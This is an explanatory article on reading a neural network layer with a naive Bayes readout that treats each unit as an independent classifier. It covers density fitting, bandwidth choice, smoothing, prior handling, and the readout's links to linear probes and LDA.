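# Reading a neural network layer by treating each unit as an independent classifier

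## Units, classes and the idea of a per-unit readout

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "shoe", "shirt" or "bag". Between the pixels and the label, the network computes several layers of intermediate numbers. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning in advance, so researchers have to work out after training what a layer holds about the class. One method takes each number in the layer by itself and records how its values are spread for shoes, for shirts and so on. For a new image, it multiplies the evidence from all the numbers, treating them as independent of one another within each class. Statisticians call this a naive Bayes classifier. Neuroscientists have used it since the 1990s to interpret recordings of brain cells. *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* (Davel, Theunissen and colleagues, 2020)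 applied it to each layer of trained image networks ("DNN" stands for deep neural network).

### Layers, units and gates

The elements of a layer go by the names unit, node and neuron. In the standard description, which Torralba, Isola and Freeman, in *Neural Networks*, set out, a unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b

The number z is the unit's pre-activation. The unit passes z through a fixed function, called the activation function, and outputs the result. Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and a layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer. Training sets the weights and biases, while z changes with every image.

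The most common activation function in the networks discussed here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves a positive pre-activation as it is and replaces anything else with zero. Davel and colleagues write it as the pre-activation z multiplied by a switch, which equals 1 when z is above zero and 0 otherwise. This switch is the unit's gate. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and 1 and a bias of 0, inputs of 0.5 and −0.4 give a pre-activation of 0.6, so the gate is on and the unit outputs 0.6. Inputs of −0.5 and 0.4 give −0.6, so the gate is off and the output is 0. A pre-activation of −3 would also give an output of 0, so the size of a negative pre-activation can't be recovered from the output.

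In a fully connected feedforward network, every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before it, and no connection skips a layer. A layer's outputs therefore determine everything that happens in the layers after it. After training, the same image always produces the same outputs.

### Decoding a class from one unit

A network encodes an image as internal values, and a decoder works backwards from those values to a guess about the image. A readout is a decoder that a researcher fits after training and that the network itself does not use. Neuroscientists distinguish encoding from decoding because a brain could encode a stimulus well and still decode it poorly, as Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*.

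For a single unit, Bayes' rule does the work. Let y be the class and z the unit's value. Then

p(y | z) = p(z | y) p(y) / Σ p(z | y′) p(y′)

where the sum runs over all classes y′. The term p(y) is the prior, the share of images that belong to class y. The term p(z | y) states how probable the value z is among images of that class, and the researcher estimates it from training images with known labels. The result, p(y | z), is the posterior: the probability of the class for someone who has seen z.

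Suppose that half of all images show shoes, and that a unit's gate is on for 80% of the shoes and 10% of everything else. If the gate is on, the probability of a shoe is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. If it is off, the probability is about 18%. These probabilities depend heavily on the prior. If only a tenth of the images showed shoes, the probability of a shoe when the gate is on would be about 47%.

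When the researcher reads the pre-activation instead of the gate, the two percentages become a curve over all possible values of z. This curve is the unit's class-conditional density, and its whole shape can matter. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model neuron that detects edges. Swapping black and white flips the sign of the neuron's response, so its average response over many images is the same for every edge orientation. The spread of its responses does depend on orientation, so a researcher who compared only averages would miss the information the neuron carries about it.

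### From one unit to a whole layer

Bayes' rule works just as well for a layer of n units, but it needs p(z₁, …, zₙ | y), the probability of the whole pattern of values within a class, which is hard to estimate. Latham and Roudi (2011), in *Role of correlations in population coding*, calculate that a full description of n neurons, each with k possible responses, takes kⁿ − 1 numbers for each stimulus. For a hundred gates, each on or off, this is about 10³⁰ numbers per class, too many to estimate from any dataset.

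The naive Bayes assumption removes the problem by decree:

p(z₁, …, zₙ | y) = p(z₁ | y) × p(z₂ | y) × … × p(zₙ | y)

Within a class, each unit's value is then independent of the other units' values. The count falls to n(k − 1) numbers per class, or a hundred for the hundred gates.

### Independent given the class, or simply independent

The assumption is easy to misread as a claim that the units are unrelated. Two units that both tend to switch on for shoes are plainly related, and they can still satisfy it. Let units A and B each have the percentages given above, and let them be independent within each group of images:

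| Images | A on | B on | Product of the two | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 80% | 80% | 64% | 64% |
| Everything else | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| All images together | 45% | 45% | 20% | 32.5% |

Across all images, the two gates are on together far more often than they would be by chance. Learning that A is on raises the probability that B is on from 45% to 72%, because an image that turns A on is more likely to show a shoe, and shoes tend to turn B on. But once the image is known to show a shoe, learning whether A is on doesn't change the probability that B is on. The gates are independent given the class, meaning that the class accounts for the entire relation between them.

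If both units instead respond to thick soles, each could still be on for 80% of shoes, but with both on together for 76%. B is then on for 95% of the shoes that turn A on. Each unit's own behavior is unchanged, as are all the curves and percentages that a naive readout would use. The difference is in the within-class dependence, which is any statistical relation between units that remains among images of the same class.

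The reverse can also happen. Yang and colleagues describe two binary neurons and a signal that depends only on whether the neurons agree. If all four combinations are equally common, the neurons are independent overall, and neither alone carries any information about the signal. Once the signal is fixed, however, each neuron's state determines the other's. A naive readout of this pair would do no better than guessing, even though the two values together determine the signal.

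### Where dependence within a class comes from

The network is deterministic, so the probabilities come from variation among the images. Shoes differ in height, brightness, angle and material, and p(z | y) describes how a unit's value varies across them.

Units in one layer receive the same inputs, so these differences affect many of them at once. For example, suppose one unit computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ + x₃, and the three inputs vary independently with equal variance among shoes. The two pre-activations then have a correlation of 0.5 within that class, solely because both contain x₁. In general, the covariance of two pre-activations within a class is wᵢᵀ Σ wⱼ, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two units' weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of their inputs for that class. This is zero only if the weights exactly cancel the inputs' variation, and even then the pre-activations may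 be dependent in subtler ways.

The same difficulty arises in networks whose units stand for logical concepts. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) assumes in one derivation that the concepts in a layer are independent, but calls this "improbable to say the least" because they depend on the same concepts upstream. The concepts do become independent given all the values of the preceding layer, but a class label is far coarser than those values, and fixing only the label leaves a great deal of shared variation.

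In brains, within-class dependence can also come from internal noise. Latham and Roudi note that cells in the retina fire differently in response to repeated showings of exactly the same stimulus. Neuroscientists use "noise correlations" for the relations between cells that remain when the stimulus is fixed. Yang and colleagues reserve "noise correlation" for variation that persists when every detail of the stimulus is the same, and propose "nuisance correlation" for variation that comes from details irrelevant to the task, such as an object's position when the task is to name the object. An ordinary trained network has no internal noise, so all of its within-class dependence is of the nuisance kind.

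### How much a layer can hold about the class

Mutual information puts a number on what one quantity reveals about another. In the definition that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, use, it is the uncertainty about one quantity minus the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the other:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here H is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, in bits. In the table above, the class (shoe or not) has an entropy of 1 bit, and gate A alone provides about 0.40 bits of information about it. Gates A and B together provide about 0.61 bits, less than twice as much, even though they are independent given the class. This kind of independence lets a researcher multiply the units' probabilities but not add up their information.

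The data-processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If the class influences the first layer only through the image, and each later layer only through the layer before it, then no layer holds more information about the class than the previous one, as *Improving the Trainability of Deep Neural Networks through Layerwise Batch-Entropy Regularization* (2022) explains for hidden layers. This holds with or without internal noise in the network. Estimates of information can still appear to violate the inequality. A review of such estimates, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), reports a network in which the third hidden layer seemed to hold less information about the input than the fourth throughout training. The third layer had fewer units, so the estimator had fewer bins for sorting the data.

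A readout is one more processing step, so the data processing inequality limits it too. If a naive readout scores higher on the sixth layer than on the first, it is extracting more of the information about the class, even though the sixth layer cannot contain more of that information than the first.

### From recorded cells to trained networks

Földiák (1993), in *The 'Ideal Homunculus'*, proposed using Bayes' rule to interpret the responses of recorded neurons. The experimenter shows an animal known stimuli many times, estimates the probability of each response given each stimulus, and uses these estimates to calculate the probability of each stimulus given a response. Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998), in *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction*, inferred a rat's position in a maze from cells that fire at particular places, multiplying the cells' probabilities as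 if they fired independently. Most pairs of cells counted as independent simply because they seldom fired together. For cells whose firing areas overlapped heavily, they called the assumption a simplifying approximation, and they noted that a better method could use the further information in correlated firing.

Researchers still decode neural activity with naive Bayes, which treats neurons as independent. *Neural representation of calling songs and their behavioral relevance*, a study of hearing in grasshoppers, lists earlier uses on smell neurons in fruit-fly larvae, visual neurons in blowflies and the motor cortex of monkeys. Researchers often use the method knowing that the independence assumption is false. *Optogenetic frequency scrambling of hippocampal theta oscillations dissociates working memory retrieval*, for example, accepts larger decoding errors in return for less computing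 time.

Davel and colleagues applied the idea to artificial networks, apparently without much concern for its history in neuroscience. They treated every node as a classifier with its own estimate of p(z | y), multiplied the estimates across a layer, and picked the class with the highest product. They addressed independence only in a parenthesis, writing "we ignore possible dependence". They stated that the network does not use these probabilities directly, and offered them as insight into the information "available locally" at each point.

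The main attraction of treating each unit independently is that the distributions are easier to fit. A layer of 100 units and a task with ten classes require 1,000 separate fits, each to a single list of numbers. *Functional Clustering Drives Encoding Improvement in a Developing Brain Network* gives the same reason for using the approach on biological data, where there are many neurons but few observations. Fitting a one-dimensional distribution for each neuron and stimulus takes fewer observations than fitting a joint distribution.

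The product also has the advantage of keeping a separate factor for each unit. A researcher can look up how strongly unit 37 counted towards "shoe" for a particular image, or leave the unit out and see whether the answer changes, without refitting anything. This suited Davel and colleagues, who wanted to describe a layer as a group of cooperating classifiers. However, these readings are only as reliable as the assumption that the units are independent. If units 37 and 52 always switch on together, the product counts the same evidence twice.

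## Choosing what to read from a unit and fitting its distribution

To build a naive readout, a researcher has to decide which number to take from each unit and how to estimate that number's distribution within each class. Davel and colleagues tried three methods on the same networks. Each starts from the unit's pre-activation z and estimates p(z | y) for every class y.

The gate estimate uses only the sign of the pre-activation z. Let q be the share of a class's training images that turn the gate on. For a new image, the estimate for that class is q if the gate is on and 1 − q if it is off. The pre-activation estimate is the height at z of a smooth curve fitted to the unit's pre-activations on all the class's training images. The combination uses 1 − q when the gate is off and the height of the curve when it is on.

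### What the combination describes

The combination is exactly the likelihood of the unit's ReLU output. The output is 0 whenever z is zero or below, so within a class it is 0 with probability 1 − q. Above zero, the output equals z and has the same density. The probability at zero and the area under the density above zero add up to (1 − q) + q = 1, as a distribution requires. With a fitted curve, the sum is only approximately 1 because smoothing moves a little area across zero.

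The readout can use a probability for the lump and a density for the curve because z alone decides which applies, so for any one image every class uses the same kind of quantity. Multiplying all of a unit's values by ten divides its densities by ten but leaves probabilities unchanged. This scale dependence cancels in Bayes' rule, as John and Langley (2013) explain in a footnote to *Estimating Continuous Distributions in Bayesian Classifiers*. The probability of a value in a tiny interval of width Δ is about the density times Δ, and Δ cancels in the division by the sum over classes. If the readout used the lump for shoes and the curve for bags at the same z, Δ would not cancel, and the answer would change with the unit's scale.

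The unit from the earlier example, on for 80% of shoes and 10% of everything else, shows how the three estimates differ. Suppose that its pre-activations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both groups, centred on 0.84 for shoes and −1.28 for the rest. These centres reproduce the two percentages. If half of all images show shoes, the probability of a shoe comes out as follows:

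| Pre-activation | Gate estimate | Pre-activation estimate | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 66% | 66% |
| −0.1 | 18% | 56% | 18% |
| −2 | 18% | 2% | 18% |

The gate is the same for values of 0.1 and 2. The combination differs between those two but is the same for −0.1 and −2, because the ReLU turns both into 0.

### How much each choice can reveal

The ReLU output is a function of the pre-activation, and the gate is a function of the ReLU output, since it is on exactly when the output is above zero. By the data-processing inequality, the information about the class can only fall or stay level along this chain:

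I(Y; pre-activation) ≥ I(Y; ReLU output) ≥ I(Y; gate)

In the example, the three quantities are about 0.52, 0.44 and 0.40 bits. They are equal when the sign of z contains all the information the unit carries about the class.

The combination discards the size of every negative pre-activation, so it holds at most as much information as the pre-activation alone. This ordering doesn't support the expectation of Davel and colleagues, who thought the combination would do best because it draws on both the discrete and the continuous information. The combination did score highest in the first layer of their networks, but that must be due to how well the curves fit or how errors add up across units.

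Which estimate to use depends on the question. The next layer receives only the ReLU output, so the combined estimate describes what the unit passes on. The pre-activation estimate may also use differences among negative values, which the ReLU removes. The gate estimate measures how much of the class can be recovered from on/off states alone.

Other activation functions have no such natural threshold. For sigmoid units, whose outputs run smoothly from 0 to 1, Davel and colleagues counted an output above 0.5 as on. For language-model units whose outputs can be large and positive or large and negative, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treated the positive and negative sides as separate features and counted roughly the 50 largest in a layer as on. Under that rule, one unit can switch on only if another switches off, so the rule creates dependence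 between the gates.

### Fitting the curve

The gate estimate needs only a count, but the other two need a density. Davel and colleagues used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every training value and adds the curves up:

p̂(z | y) = (1 / nh) Σ K((z − zᵢ) / h)

The sum runs over the n training images of class y, zᵢ is the pre-activation of image i, and K is the kernel, usually the standard normal density. The bandwidth h sets the width of each bell. Sheather (2004), in *Density Estimation*, notes that the shape of the kernel makes little practical difference, while the bandwidth is critical. The estimate shows spurious bumps when h is too small and flattens real ones when h is too large.

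In Sheather's approximation, the squared bias of the estimate grows with h⁴ and its variance shrinks with 1/(nh). The two balance at a bandwidth proportional to n^(−1/5), with a constant that depends on how sharply the unknown density bends. Silverman's rule fills in that constant by assuming a normal distribution:

h = 1.06 × s × n^(−1/5)

where s is the standard deviation of the class's values. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures that Davel and colleagues used, has 6,000 training images per class. For a unit whose values have a standard deviation of 1, the rule gives a bandwidth of about 0.19.

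The rule often smooths too much when the distribution isn't normal. Suppose half of a class's values cluster around −3 and half around 3, each cluster with a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation is about 3.2, so the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.59, but it would give 0.21 for either cluster alone. A common variant lowers 1.06 to 0.9 and replaces the standard deviation s with the interquartile range divided by 1.34 when that is smaller.

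Methods that estimate the bandwidth from the data also have weaknesses. Least-squares cross-validation, which leaves out each value in turn, tends to give too small a bandwidth. Sheather shows a sample of 500 values from a normal distribution for which it gave 0.059, while the best bandwidth was 0.315. The Sheather–Jones method, which first estimates how sharply the density bends, gave 0.277. Sheather advises drawing the estimate at several bandwidths. The equivalent for a readout is repeating the whole classification at, say, half and double the chosen bandwidth.

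Davel and colleagues do not state which kernel or bandwidth they used. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose both, and that choice could partly explain a gap between the gate and pre-activation estimates. One fixed bandwidth for every unit would work poorly. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) report in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, and they recommend rescaling the values first.

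### Gaussian fits and histograms

The simplest alternative is to fit a single Gaussian, or normal distribution, which takes only a mean and a standard deviation per class. John and Langley compared this with kernel estimates in naive Bayes classifiers on 11 small data sets. The kernel version was significantly more accurate on five, less accurate on two, and about equal on four. Switching to kernel estimates raised accuracy from 43% to 66% on a set of glass samples but lowered it from 83% to 80% on heart-disease records.

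The heart-disease result shows how a narrow bandwidth can fit artifacts in the data. John and Langley set the bandwidth h to 1/√n, regardless of the spread of the values. Some blood pressures were rounded to the nearest ten, and the kernel estimate reproduced the rounding as a row of peaks. When blood pressure was left out, both versions scored 84.66%. For 6,000 samples, the same formula gives a bandwidth of 0.013, about a fourteenth of what Silverman's rule gives at unit variance.

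Histograms don't use bell curves, but they need a bin width and a starting point. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, shows that moving the starting point alone can change the apparent width and separation of peaks. A histogram is also less accurate for smooth densities because its bias is proportional to the bin width, while a kernel estimate's bias is proportional to the square of the bandwidth. The gate estimate is a histogram with two bins that meet at zero. It can't follow the shape of the distribution, but it needs no tuning, and the network itself treats values differently on either side of zero.

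### How far unit values depart from a normal distribution

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that Gaussian fits are adequate. They measured the values of single units within single classes in two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2. The average skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, was close to 0 on all five data sets. The average kurtosis, which is high when extreme values are common, was between 3.0 and 4.0, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Between 91% and 100% of the units passed a test of "practical" normality, which allowed the cumulative distribution to differ from the normal one by up to 10 percentage points.

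These results are weaker than they look. Averaging over units lets opposite skews cancel out. The test is also barely sensitive to the tails. A unit with 1% of its values more than three standard deviations above the mean would pass, although a normal distribution has only 0.13% there. Finally, the units were coordinates of the hidden state passed between a language model's layers, not direct outputs of an activation function.

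Other measurements show much heavier tails. *Sliding Networks* (2026) reports that pre-activations in the first block of a trained transformer had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 29 to 79, up from nearly zero before training, though the median over all blocks was only 0.5. *Geometry, Not Statistics* (2026) reports an excess kurtosis of 30 at the third layer of an image network with ReLU units.

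However, neither measurement describes the distribution of a single unit within a class. *Sliding Networks* compared the units of a layer on one input at a time, and *Geometry, Not Statistics* pooled images, channels and positions. Pooling units with different variances produces heavy tails even if each unit is normally distributed. The safest conclusion is that normality varies by layer and by type of unit, so a researcher should check it on the units in question. Sajjad and colleagues similarly note that a Gaussian probe for language models had to be confined to neurons that fit its assumption.

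### Where the fits fail

**A zero count.** In the later layers of their networks, Davel and colleagues found that each unit was on for either none or almost all of a class's images. Suppose a unit is off for all 6,000 training images of shoes but on for a new one. The raw gate estimate for "shoe" is 0, so the product over the layer is also 0, and the correct class is ruled out regardless of the other units. The symptoms are probabilities of exactly zero and logarithms of minus infinity, or an undefined answer if every class's product is zero.

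The standard remedy is to act as if the researcher had seen two more images of the class, one with the gate on and one with it off. If k of n images switch the unit on, the estimate becomes

q̂ = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the average value of q given the data, if all values from 0 to 1 were equally plausible beforehand. For the shoes it gives 1/6,002, whose natural logarithm is −8.7. If all 6,000 images of some other class switch the unit on, the gate now favours that class by a factor of 6,001. That is still strong evidence, about as much as four units that each favour the class by a factor of 8, but other units can now outweigh it. The correction matters for a count of zero even when data are plentiful, because it replaces an infinite penalty with a finite one. For ordinary counts, such priors matter little when data are plentiful, as John and Langley remark. Davel and colleagues mention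 no smoothing.

A dead unit outputs zero for every training image. Its gate and ReLU output carry no information, but its pre-activation may still vary below zero in a way that depends on the class. A pre-activation readout can therefore extract evidence from a unit that contributes nothing to the network. Smoothing the gate probabilities causes another problem when classes differ in size. If a new image switches the unit on, the estimated probability of that event is 1/602 for a class with 600 training images and 1/6,002 for one with 6,000. This favors the smaller class by a factor of about ten only because it has fewer training images. Fitting a density directly to a dead unit's outputs fails because their standard deviation, and therefore the bandwidth, is zero.

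The normal density falls off so fast that small errors in a fit become enormous far from the centre. If two classes are centred on zero, with fitted standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, a value of 10 is about 3.6 million times more likely under the second class, although the two fits barely differ where nearly all the data lie.

Gaussian kernels have the same weakness beyond the last training value. Suppose the bandwidth is 0.19, the largest training value is 4.0 for one class and 4.2 for another, and the other values lie well below these. A new value of 5 then favours the second class by a factor of about 146 because of a single training image. At a bandwidth of 0.013, both densities would be so small that ordinary computer arithmetic would round them to zero. Huge log-likelihood ratios from a few units on a few images are a sign of this problem.

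A researcher can limit the damage by capping each unit's log-likelihood ratio or by mixing a little of a broad distribution into every class's density. Silverman describes kernels that widen where data are sparse. But a cap can discard useful evidence. According to *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), the most reliable signals of a concept in transformers lie in the extreme upper tail of its scores. That finding concerns whole concepts rather than single units, but it is a reason to choose the cap by testing it.

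Scoring the same images used to fit the density inflates the estimate for their own class, because each image places a kernel on its own value. With a bandwidth of 0.013 and 6,000 samples, that kernel adds about 0.005 to the estimate. The true density of a standard normal distribution is only 0.004 at three standard deviations from the centre, so the image's own kernel more than doubles the estimate there. Silverman shows that the likelihood of the fitting data grows without limit as the density shrinks to spikes on the samples, so choosing the bandwidth that maximizes training likelihood would always drive it to zero.

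If each training image's own kernel is included when scoring that image, the readout scores far better on training images than on new ones. Leaving out that kernel removes this effect, but a second bias remains because the network was trained on the same images. Its units may separate the classes more cleanly for those images than for new ones. Fitting the densities on images that weren't used to train the network avoids both problems but leaves a smaller sample.

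### Checking a unit on held-out images

All of these failures show up in one number per unit, the held-out log-loss. The researcher sets aside m labelled images, turns the unit's fitted distributions into class probabilities with Bayes' rule, and averages the penalty for the correct class:

L = −(1/m) Σ log₂ p̂(yᵢ | zᵢ)

A readout that ignores the unit and always predicts the class frequencies has a loss of H(Y), which is 3.32 bits for ten equally common classes. Subtracting the unit's loss L from H(Y) gives the unit's measured contribution. On average, this can't exceed the true mutual information I(Y; Z), because any error in the fitted probabilities adds to the loss. If the difference is clearly negative, the unit's evidence makes the classifier worse, at least when the unit is used alone. An infinite loss comes from an unsmoothed zero count.

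*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) describes a related score in a probe that fits Gaussians to a language model's neurons. The probe first tests each neuron alone and gives the top rank to the one with the highest log-likelihood for the concept.

Log-loss can also reveal a poor fit, because a unit's pre-activation carries at least as much information as its ReLU output, which carries at least as much as its gate. With perfect fits, the unit in the earlier example would have a log-loss of 0.60 bits when read by its gate, 0.56 by its ReLU output and 0.48 by its pre-activation. If the pre-activation estimate instead had a loss of 0.70 bits on a large held-out set, the fitted curve would have to be the cause. The researcher could try other bandwidths until the loss fell, then measure the final accuracy on images that weren't used to choose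 the bandwidth.

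## Multiplying the units into a classifier for the whole layer

Once every unit has a fitted distribution for each class, classifying a new image takes only addition. The researcher looks up p(zᵢ | y) for every unit i and class y, takes the logarithms, and computes one score per class:

S(y) = log p(y) + log p(z₁ | y) + … + log p(z_N | y)

where N is the number of units. The class with the highest score is the readout's answer. To turn the scores into probabilities, the researcher subtracts the highest score from all of them, raises e to each result, and divides by the total. Bayes' rule also has a denominator, but it is the same for every class and so can't change their order, as Mitchell (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, points out.

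Adding logarithms ranks the classes in the same order as multiplying probabilities, without the risk that the product becomes too small for a computer to store. A hundred factors of 0.0001 multiply to 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, while their natural logarithms sum to about −921. Davel and colleagues also summed logarithms. The calculation takes very little computing power. Roth, Pernkopf and colleagues (2020), in *On Resource-Efficient Bayesian Network Classifiers and Deep Neural Networks*, recommend such classifiers for devices with little memory and power because they need only N + 1 log-probabilities per class and no multiplication. For 100 gates and ten classes, that means adding 1,010 stored numbers.

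### Three units and two classes

Suppose a tenth of all images show shoes, and a layer has three units, read by their gates. Unit A is on for 80% of shoe images and 10% of other images, unit B for 60% and 30%, and unit C for 20% and 50%. A new image turns A and B on and leaves C off.

| Term | Shoe | Log | Everything else | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.1 | −2.303 | 0.9 | −0.105 |
| A on | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.1 | −2.303 |
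| B on | 0.6 | −0.511 | 0.3 | −1.204 |
| C off | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| Total | | −3.260 | | −4.305 |

"Shoe" scores 1.045 higher, so the odds are e^1.045, or 2.84 to 1, which is a probability of 74%. The units multiply the odds of "shoe" by 8, 2 and 1.6, a combined factor of 25.6, and the prior divides this by 9. Unit C being off is evidence for "shoe" because the unit is off more often for shoes than for other images.

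### Counting the prior only once

Multiplying the posteriors computed for each unit can give the wrong classification. In the example, the probability of a shoe is 47% given A alone, 18% given B alone and 15% given C alone. Multiplying these posteriors for each class and rescaling gives a probability of only 3.4% for a shoe, so the readout now picks the wrong side.

The mistake is that every posterior already contains the prior, so a product of N posteriors contains it N times. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, give the correct rule in both forms. Either the researcher multiplies the likelihoods and includes the prior once, or multiplies the posteriors and removes the surplus:

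p(y | z₁, …, z_N) ∝ p(y)^(1−N) × p(y | z₁) × … × p(y | z_N)

For the three units, this means dividing each class's product by the square of its prior, which restores the 74%.

The error grows quickly with the width of the layer. Suppose two classes have priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and the layer has 100 units that carry no information. Each unit's posterior equals the prior, so the correct odds are 9 to 1, but multiplying the posteriors gives 9¹⁰⁰ to 1. If each unit's output were instead twice as likely under the rarer class, the evidence for that class would be overwhelming, yet the product would still favour the common one. The units' likelihood ratios in favour of the rarer class would have to exceed 9 on geometric average to change the result. One can check for this bug by adding a unit that outputs the same value for every image, which should leave the probabilities unchanged.

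When all classes have equal priors, the surplus prior factors are the same for every class and cancel. For example, *The Spatiotemporal Organization of Motor Cortex Activity Supporting Manual Dexterity* (2025) decoded experimental conditions from up to 100 recorded units. It describes a product of posteriors, but its formula multiplies likelihoods. The two agree because the conditions were equally probable.

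Davel and colleagues compute a posterior for each unit and then "multiply the probability estimates", without specifying whether they mean the posteriors or the likelihoods. Multiplying posteriors would count the class prior once per unit instead of once overall. The choice makes no difference on Fashion-MNIST, where all classes have the same number of images, but the handwritten digits of MNIST are only nearly balanced: about 11.2% of the training images show a 1 and 9.0% show a 5. Each surplus prior would favour "1" over "5" by a factor of only 1.24, but the 99 surplus priors in a layer of 100 units would together favour it by a factor of more than two billion. A few sharply selective gates in a late layer can outweigh even that, so the choice probably affected few of their results, though it could change the prediction in some close cases in an early layer.

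### With gates, the readout is a weighted sum

Let gᵢ be 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. Let qᵢ be the share of shoes that turn it on and rᵢ the share of other images that do. The unit's log-likelihood ratio is log(qᵢ / rᵢ) when it is on and log((1 − qᵢ) / (1 − rᵢ)) when it is off. The difference between these two is what switching the unit on adds to the score, so the log-odds of a shoe are

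b + w₁g₁ + … + w_N g_N, with wᵢ = log [qᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / (rᵢ(1 − qᵢ))]

The constant b is the prior log-odds plus what every unit would contribute if it were off. In the example, the weights are 3.58 for A, 1.25 for B and −1.39 for C, and b is −3.79. With A and B on, the sum is 1.05, which matches the earlier result apart from rounding.

The readout is therefore a linear classifier of the gates. Like a single unit in a network, it compares a weighted sum plus a bias with zero. Marvin Minsky and Oliver Selfridge made this observation about independent inputs in a 1961 paper, according to a list of Minsky's publications at MIT. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, which is about the perceptron, an early learning machine, cites their result as one reason that linear separation matters in mathematics.

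With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and bias, and the naive readout picks the class with the highest sum. Roth and colleagues note that a network's output layer does the same computation. However, the network learns its output weights together, while the naive readout calculates each weight from one unit's percentages.

A linear form also can't handle the earlier example in which the signal depends on whether two binary neurons agree. The score would have to be positive when both are on and when both are off, so w₁ + w₂ + b and b would both be positive, and so would their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. It would have to be negative when only one is on, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b would both be negative. But these also add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which can't be both positive and negative, so no weights can work. *Geometric Implications of the Naive Bayes Assumption* (2013) collects classic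 results about what these classifiers can and can't express.

Spike counts from biological neurons also lead to a linear rule. *Ensembles of Spiking Neural Networks* (Neculae, Rhodes and Brown, 2020) describes a Bayes decoder in which each neuron's count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a fixed rate. If neuron j fires at rate fⱼ(y) for class y and emits nⱼ spikes in time T, its log-likelihood is nⱼ log fⱼ(y) − T fⱼ(y), plus terms that are the same for every class. The weight on each spike is the logarithm of the firing rate. The term −T fⱼ(y) penalizes a class when a neuron that normally fires for it stays silent. The paper's population vector decoder instead averages class preferences, weighted by firing rate, so a silent neuron has no effect.

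### Gaussian units, linear probes and linear discriminant analysis

Now suppose the researcher reads pre-activations and fits a Gaussian to each class. If a unit has mean μ₁ for shoes, mean μ₀ for everything else and the same variance σ² for both, the squared terms in z cancel, and the log-likelihood ratio is

z (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ² − (μ₁² − μ₀²) / 2σ²

as Mitchell derives. The weight is the difference between the means divided by the variance. The unit in the previous section, with means of 0.84 and −1.28 and a variance of 1, has a weight of 2.12 and a constant of 0.47. A pre-activation of 0.1 gives log-odds of 0.68, which is the 66% in the earlier table.

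The naive readout has the same form as a linear probe, the usual tool for testing what information a layer contains about a class. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on all of the layer's values at once, often by logistic regression, which fits the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Logistic regression has no formula for the best weights, so training approaches them in small steps. Each step changes a unit's weight in proportion to the sum, over training images, of the unit's value times the current prediction error. That error depends on all the units, so each unit's weight depends on how well the others already predict the label. In the naive readout, by contrast, adding a unit leaves the other units' weights unchanged.

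Linear discriminant analysis, or LDA, lies between the two. Like the naive readout, it fits Gaussians to the classes, but it fits them to all the units jointly, with one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. Its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are now lists of means. The naive readout with shared variances is LDA with every off-diagonal entry of Σ set to zero. Take two units with variance 1 and a within-class correlation of 0.5, where the class means differ by 1 for unit A and not at all for unit B. The naive weights are 1 and 0, while the LDA weights are 1.33 and −0.67. Unit B says nothing about the class by itself, but subtracting part of it removes some of the variation that it shares with A.

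Estimating the extra covariance entries takes data. LDA on 100 units and ten classes has 6,059 parameters by the count in *Discriminative vs Informative Learning* (Rubinstein and Hastie, 1997), and 5,050 of them belong to the covariance matrix. The naive version replaces that matrix with 100 variances, which reduces the total to 1,109.

Rubinstein and Hastie also compared LDA with logistic regression on simulated data, using 100 training sets with five observations per class. When the classes were Gaussian, LDA misclassified 7.6% of cases and logistic regression 8.1%. In another simulation, where the classes did not fit LDA's assumptions, LDA misclassified 9.6% and logistic regression 4.1%. Fitting densities makes better use of a small training set when the densities have the right shape, but the loss in accuracy when they have the wrong shape can be much larger than the gain.

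### With flexible densities, the readout adds up curves

If the two classes have different variances, the squared terms no longer cancel, and a unit's contribution becomes a parabola. With kernel densities it can have almost any shape:

log-odds = constant + f₁(z₁) + … + f_N(z_N)

where fᵢ(zᵢ) is the unit's log-likelihood ratio, log p̂(zᵢ | shoe) − log p̂(zᵢ | other). Statisticians call a sum of one curve per variable an additive model. Rubinstein and Hastie prove that naive Bayes is a special case of the generalized additive model, which normally fits all the curves together.

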